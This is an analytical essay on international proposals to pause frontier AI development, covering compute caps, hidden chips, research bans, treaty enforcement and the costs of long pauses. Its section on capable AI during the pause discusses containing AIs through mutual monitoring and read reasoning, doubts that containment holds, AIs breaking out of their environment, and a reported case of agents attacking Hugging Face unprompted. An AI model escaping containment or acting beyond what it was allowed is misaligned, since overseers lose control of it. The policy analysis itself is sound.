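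This estimate depends on the first count of chips. If China has 8% of the 200 million, the 500,000 hidden chips are about 3% of its stock, compared with the 1.5% that governments would miss under the group's estimate that they could locate 98.5%. But smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute in 2025. If inspectors missed a third, the project would have about five million chips. Under the rule that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, it would then take about three years instead of fourteen, and a five-year pause would be too long. Later inspections of the monitored sites would not reveal the mistake.

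The paper predicts that other defences, namely lie detectors and better verification, will expose any secret programme by 2040. It suggests that inspectors would probably find one of that size even without them. But working lie detectors are only a forecast, so a pause that began soon could not count on them.

Theft could also shorten the time. In the authors' default forecast, AI takes only two months to go from the level of top experts to superintelligence, although that forecast is for companies with far more chips. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms might also shorten the time. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one commenter argues that few new designs have worked with much less compute than frontier AI uses. If so, such a breakthrough is less likely during a five-year pause, but the limits should still be reviewed every year.

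### Whether the two governments would agree

Plan A conflicts with current American policy. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits export controls with defending their large advantage in compute. Plan A would give up much of that advantage. Davidson also worries that if the plan broke down, China could win the race that followed, because it would have caught up in both chips and algorithms.

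It is unclear how much China wants such a deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence but want AI to strengthen many industries (Chan (2026)). They would therefore give up less under a ban on superintelligence, but they may also be less willing to open their data centres to prevent it. Two critics whose objections Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think that China would reject a deal that kept it behind the United States, which would reject any deal that didn't. Another critic can't imagine Canadian voters accepting Chinese data centres because Canada is easy to attack.

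The plan also faces domestic obstacles. The authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a president who believed in the danger would nationalise those companies, leaving little room for the plan's many competing developers.

Mowshowitz replies that politics looks fixed until a crisis, and that few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes agreeing in advance on events that would make both sides more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have quickly crossed earlier red lines. A crisis would still help most if the terms were already prepared. Ryan Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely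 to happen, but that its core of verification and strong transparency would be useful even in a partial or badly executed version.

### Capable AI in use during the pause

A pause on training doesn't make the existing models safe. Plan A proposes using those five years to do safety research with millions or billions of AIs as able as the best human experts. One author estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well, compared with 50% for a ten-year slowdown that only caps compute and 20% for no slowdown. These are guesses by someone who helped write the plan, but they show how much of the expected benefit comes from what the AIs do during the delay.

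The plan relies on containment rather than on the assumption that these AIs share human goals. The AIs work in guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people read their reasoning and repeatedly test the defences. AIs that do AI research run only in the research centres. Operators must keep full logs for other dangerous work, such as building robots or studying pandemics. Only models behind the frontier may run without any record.

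Critics doubt that containment would hold. One commenter thinks it may already have become impossible with the first models that reasoned at length. The authors reply that if containment fails for AIs at the level of top experts, governments should pause at whatever lower level it works. That rule is sensible, but someone has to recognise the failure in time, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Nate Soares of MIRI worries that humans and AIs working together on alignment would converge on wrong answers, and that people would press on regardless. He still thinks that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

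The AIs could also help break the agreement. Davidson warns that a government could set millions of them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and proposes that AIs everywhere should refuse such work. But people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

Even obedient AIs would change a great deal. In the scenario, they can soon do most white-collar jobs, and the American government pays each citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. A reader would prefer to pause general capabilities as soon as possible and let the AI of 2026 spread through the economy over the next 50 to 100 years. A pause at today's level would avoid most of these dangers, but the AIs would be much less help with alignment.

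### What a five-year pause could leave out

The table assumes a pause at roughly the present level of capability, with chip output capped from the first day.

| Measure left out | Why it may be unnecessary | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of phones and home computers | Training would still take a large number of devices | Someone finds an efficient way to link weak devices |
| General ban on algorithmic research | A falling compute limit can offset slow progress | At threefold progress, the limit drops below today's monitoring threshold in the fifth year |
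| Halt to chip production | The cap holds the stock to 5.6 times its first size | Governments impose the cap late |
| New chips with built-in checks | Inspectors and separate devices can do the work | Gaps at small sites, especially if the pause continues |
| Publication of all research | Auditors can check compliance without it | Fewer people can challenge a bad safety decision |
| Mutual chip destruction | Fewer chips accumulate | A government that leaves keeps its chips |

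Leaving out mutual destruction is the biggest simplification, and it is tolerable because chip production is capped. Under the cap, the stock of chips would grow 5.6-fold, which by the AI Futures Project's rule would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to about three and a half months. That is a poor margin, but it gives governments time to respond without bombing anything. If factories produced freely, the stock would grow a hundredfold and the explosion would take about two weeks.

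A government should not cut back on the register by postponing the search for clusters of sixteen chips. The search is slow and unpopular, but those clusters could become dangerous before the pause ends. If the parties might renew the pause, they should also keep developing the new chips with built-in checks.

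## Measures for a pause of a decade or more

A pause of ten years or more needs many measures that a five-year pause can omit, especially restrictions on research and on the machines that make chips. Plan A would let AI advance for several years before pausing. MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI, which advocate the longer pause, would instead stop the development of more capable AI and leave the decision about restarting for later.

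### How long compute limits can last

A treaty can leave clusters of sixteen H100s unmonitored only while they are too weak to train a forbidden system in about a year. The formula for a loophole's opening date also gives the fastest rate of algorithmic progress at which this stays true. The table shows that rate as a share of the historical rate, which is threefold a year. The lower figure in each range is for a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train when the pause begins, and the higher figure is for one that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

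| Length of pause | Violators' chips stop improving | Violators' chips improve 1.4-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten years | 57% to 78% | 26% to 47% |
| Twenty years | 28% to 39% | 8% at most |
| Thirty years | 19% to 26% | Impossible |

Halting larger training runs might by itself slow algorithmic progress to between a half and a quarter of its previous rate. If violators' chips stopped improving, that would be enough for a ten-year pause, but a twenty-year pause would need a rate near a quarter, and even that might be too fast for thirty years. If violators could keep upgrading their chips, algorithmic progress would have to almost stop for a pause to last twenty years. A very long pause therefore needs additional measures to slow progress in both algorithms and chips.

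Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches to AI that need far fewer chips than current methods. People learn from much less data than AI systems do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. Nobody knows when someone will find one, but it is more likely to happen in thirty years than in five. A limit on FLOP would give no warning of such a discovery.

### Restricting research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. An international technical body would class each activity as either controlled, meaning that officials monitor and review it, or prohibited. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited work. Research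 on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

Scher and colleagues tie the article restricting research to a long halt more closely than any other article. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that, without them, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They admit that the restrictions have to be fairly broad within AI, even if they do little damage outside it.

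A list of approved training methods would help to enforce the research ban. Any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would read the code beforehand. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research somewhere. Over decades, the list would keep most legal training at roughly the techniques of its first year. Each addition would weaken the compute limit a little, so the officials who maintain the list would in effect decide how fast AI improves.

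Article IX deals with the researchers themselves. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the forbidden areas. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people it covers:

| Group | Rough number of people |
| --- | --- |
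| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Governments could monitor 5,000 people without changing daily life for anyone else. But as algorithms improve, people further down the table could do dangerous work. For chip production, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, because a small group can't build a chip factory.

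A pause would become easier to maintain over time in one respect, because within twenty years many of today's experts would retire or change fields, and the ban on teaching would leave few successors. The draft's model for moving experts to other work is a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The loss of expertise would also make it harder to resume development safely, because the people in charge would be mostly beginners.

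A long pause would need controls on the use of existing models as well as inspections of training, because those models can now do part of AI research. The draft assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training because, according to its notes, the systems of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on use are more invasive and may not work.

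### Keeping the limits strict for decades

Besides the ceiling and the monitoring threshold, MIRI's draft sets a third compute limit, which forbids anyone to use more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those, but they can forbid large improvements. This limit matters more as the years pass, because better methods would let people improve an old model more with the same compute.

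The technical body would test newly trained models to see whether any limit had become too loose. Its director could then lower the limit immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need the approval of the executive council, where the United States and China would have to agree. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. But either country could also weaken the agreement by refusing to lower a limit.

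The council would also have to approve every inspection of a suspected secret site. Read literally, this rule would let China and the United States each block inspections on its own territory. The two governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence services for the cases that matter most. A better rule for a long pause would deny the suspected country a vote and lower the limits automatically unless both governments objected.

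Chip consolidation, required by Article V, would become more useful over time. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters above the 16-chip ceiling might have to move to larger sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Once most chips are in a few declared places, inspections would take fewer people, and governments could disable the chips quickly if someone broke the agreement.

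### Consumer hardware

The 16-chip ceiling is meant to leave ordinary people alone, but ordinary computers could eventually become fast enough to reach it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which fits a gaming machine better than a cheap laptop. Such a machine would need to become 48 to 160 times faster to match sixteen H100s. That would take 10 to 13 years if it improved as quickly as AI chips have recently gained performance per dollar, or 14 to 18 years at the slower rate since the early 2010s.

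Governments would then have to raise the ceiling, register millions of home computers or stop home computers from getting that fast. The draft relies mainly on the last option. Its restrictions on chip research apply to AI chips first, and Scher and colleagues say the restrictions could extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Officials then wouldn't have to monitor people's computers, but gamers, film studios and scientists would have to use much the same graphics chips for decades. Governments could probably avoid this choice in a ten-year pause, but in a twenty-year pause they would probably have to make it, and make it early, because new chips take years to design.

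### Chipmaking machines and countries that stay outside

Under MIRI's draft, member countries could normally buy AI chips from each other, but the council would have to approve each sale of the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for machines by noting that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. A country might join the agreement, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap annual chip production so that a departing country would have fewer chips. Neither rule would do much in a six-month pause, since nobody can build a chip factory that fast.

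Countries outside the agreement would get neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. They would need permission to buy other advanced chips, and the draft counts as advanced any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Factories have used that technology since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in phones and most computers, which would be a severe penalty for a modern economy.

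In a separate article on non-members, MIRI also proposes banning imports of non-members' AI services and imposing legal penalties on researchers who move there to continue forbidden work. Poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. MIRI accepts that a country with few chips could eventually compensate with better algorithms, but expects this to take many years. A five-year pause may end before then, but a pause of several decades can't rely on the chip shortage to hold non-members back, so it needs almost every country to join.

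MIRI wants its draft agreement to have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and North Korea left it to do so. A similar failure rate would be far too high for an AI pause if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Their draft therefore lets members attack a project that sanctions haven't stopped, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with air strikes. Over several decades, governments would probably face some false alarms, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to help prevent.

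How much force a long pause needs depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. In an example from Carlsmith, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence alone, 60% if a rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back. Each country may then prefer to hold back if the other does, even without penalties. Miotti (2026), writing on behalf of ControlAI, makes a similar appeal to self-interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would race anyway, and a thirty-year pause has to survive many changes of government.

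### Leaving the agreement and ending the pause

A country leaving MIRI's draft agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, give up or permanently disable its chipmaking machines and every cluster above the 16-chip ceiling. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country from leaving, but nobody could easily impose them on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options that the draft leaves out. Each superpower could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or the chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.

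The conditions for ending the pause are open to debate. Scher and colleagues suggest several years of success in solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added condition would probably make the pause longer.

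The requirement for a record of success is the hardest to interpret. The same paper argues that the most difficult alignment problems may appear only in very capable systems, which the pause forbids. Researchers could spend twenty years solving every problem in weaker models without showing that their methods work on stronger ones. Governments would eventually have to let the monitored project build a more capable system and accept part of the risk that the pause was meant to avoid.

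### ControlAI's twenty years

In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep humanity safe from extinction by AI for at least twenty years. In the first of its three phases, countries would immediately adopt laws and build institutions to prevent superintelligence for that long. In the second, international bodies would keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states. In the third, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and design AI that is safe from the start.

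The plan bases much of what it forbids on what an AI can do, whereas MIRI's draft relies mainly on FLOP. It would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment and "unbounded" AIs, and it would limit how generally intelligent a system can be. The ban on AIs improving AIs covers existing models that do research, a danger that MIRI's draft handles poorly. But inspectors would find this ban much harder to check than a limit on chips, and it would outlaw the way leading laboratories now work. A blogger objected in *Note 1* (2024) that these conditions are fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular.

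*Appendix B* of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes an alternative that limits both training and use. Training could use up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and an AI could run at no more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s deliver. The training limit would barely constrain developers at first, since it is about the size of the largest runs in late 2026. For the same reason, it leaves little margin for better algorithms and would have to be lowered often to stay effective for ten years.

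A fixed twenty-year pause lets governments work out what has to stay in place for that long, but it also gives people an end date to prepare for.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A more drastic option is to destroy the existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the pause would then have to rebuild factories, suppliers and expertise before it could train anything large. Scher and colleagues estimate rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other governments plenty of time to notice and intervene. If the chips remain, a country that openly leaves the pause can start training as soon as it takes control of them.

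Dismantling the AI industry would make a small hidden stock of chips much more valuable. A stock of 10,000 H100s is about 0.04% of the world's AI computing power today, but it would be all of it if everyone else destroyed their chips. Its owner might be the only one able to run existing models on a large scale, which could bring military and commercial advantages even without training a new model. Other governments would have no chips with which to restart their own programmes in response, so they would have to find the hidden chips and seize or destroy them.

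Governments therefore have to search for hidden chips before they destroy the known ones. If inspectors found 98.5% of 25 million chips and governments destroyed those, 375,000 would remain hidden. Whoever held them could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight days, and nobody else would have comparable computing power, so destroying the known chips at that stage could be worse than keeping them under guard.

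If the hidden stock is much smaller, chip failures start to help the inspectors. If 10,000 hidden H100s fail at 9% a year and nobody makes replacements, they can perform only about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before they have all failed. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take them almost 15 years, and a stock of 5,000 could never finish it. Inspections would also be easier because any large AI data centre would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to check what it was computing.

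Better algorithms could still offset the failure of hidden chips. At an annual failure rate of 9%, the hidden stock becomes less dangerous only if algorithms improve by less than about 10% a year, a twelfth of their historical rate. Dismantling chips therefore can't replace research restrictions. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling because they think monitoring can work and the extra warning time isn't clearly worth the loss of all AI services. Dismantling would also delay a safe restart. If researchers solved alignment in year fifteen, people might have to wait until year twenty-five for enough chips to use the solution.

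### What a very long pause would cost

People would keep the AI systems they have, and MIRI's draft makes exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases even above the compute ceiling. But people would miss any benefits that more general systems might have brought. That loss is hard to estimate. It grows with every year of delay, and it is permanent for people who die of a disease that AI could have cured.

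More capable AI might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If a twenty-year pause cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%, it would improve humanity's chance of survival only if the other extinction risks that AI would have removed came to less than about 0.25% a year. If the first ten years achieved most of the improvement, the second ten would need a much stronger justification, because they would add less safety while the other dangers continued.

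Carlsmith accepts that delay has such costs but thinks many opponents of restraint avoid the main question. In Carlsmith's view, those who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but would still refuse to do so, are accepting that humanity would die in that case. Carlsmith still expects that the costs of restraint could sometimes outweigh its benefits, even while AI poses a serious risk. Weighing costs against benefits in this way is a better guide for a pause of several decades than a promise to continue it whatever happens.

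The pause would also slow some of the safety research it is meant to make time for, because researchers could not study more capable models or use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may be unable to solve alignment quickly and that people may be unable to trust its answers, so they consider it irresponsible to depend entirely on its help. These doubts are a good reason not to rely on AI help, but a weaker reason to go without it for thirty years. Carlsmith would continue serious technical work alongside any effort to restrain AI.

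The research ban would restrict speech as well as laboratory work. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and Scher and colleagues use this as a precedent. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear weapons design was also a small field from the beginning, whereas machine learning is a standard university subject. Students and companies use it every day for work unrelated to superintelligence.

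Surveillance and the concentration of power may be the most serious long-term drawbacks. Two governments would decide which AI research the rest of the world may do, hold a veto over changes and have the right to attack projects that break the rules. Both would gain tools they could use against critics at home. Carlsmith doubts that a world authority with state-like powers would be desirable even if it made AI safer.

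Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. The comparison with a handful of owners is persuasive for a pause that lasts until better institutions are ready, but it doesn't show how people would end the surveillance afterwards. Officials who have monitored researchers for thirty years may not want to stop. The draft could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish how often they use their powers and by making those powers expire separately from the limits on AI.

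### A series of shorter pauses

Governments might find it easier to agree to a short pause and renew it than to commit themselves for decades, but the pause could end at every renewal. A ten-year pause in six-month terms needs 19 renewals. If each has a 98% chance of success, the pause has only a 68% chance of lasting the full ten years. A twenty-year pause in five-year terms needs only three renewals, so it has a 73% chance of lasting even if each has a 90% chance of success. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause is more likely to last if its terms are long.

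Some measures also work badly when they are adopted for short terms. Governments can renew a limit on training or an inspector's mandate without much trouble. But if a research ban lapses for a few months, people can publish everything they have held back. No government would dismantle its chip industry for a five-year term, and chip companies that expect the rules to end in two years will keep planning new factories. Researchers who expect the same will wait instead of changing careers.

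MIRI proposes phasing in an agreement gradually instead of renewing it repeatedly. The United States and China would start with joint promises and limited transparency, then notify each other of large training runs, and then test inspections while they negotiated binding limits. The resulting agreement would continue indefinitely, with a review every three years. The gradual start would give both governments time to build trust, but algorithms and hidden chips would keep improving in the meantime.

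An agreement that combined open-ended and renewable measures might be more acceptable. The chip register, the controls on chipmaking machines and the core research restrictions would continue until both governments agreed to end them, while the ban on training more capable systems would need renewal every five years. If the ban lapsed, developers could resume training, but inspectors would still know where the chips were and no country could suddenly expand its chip factories. Governments would have to accept the open-ended measures before they knew how long the pause would last, and a government that expected only one five-year term might refuse.
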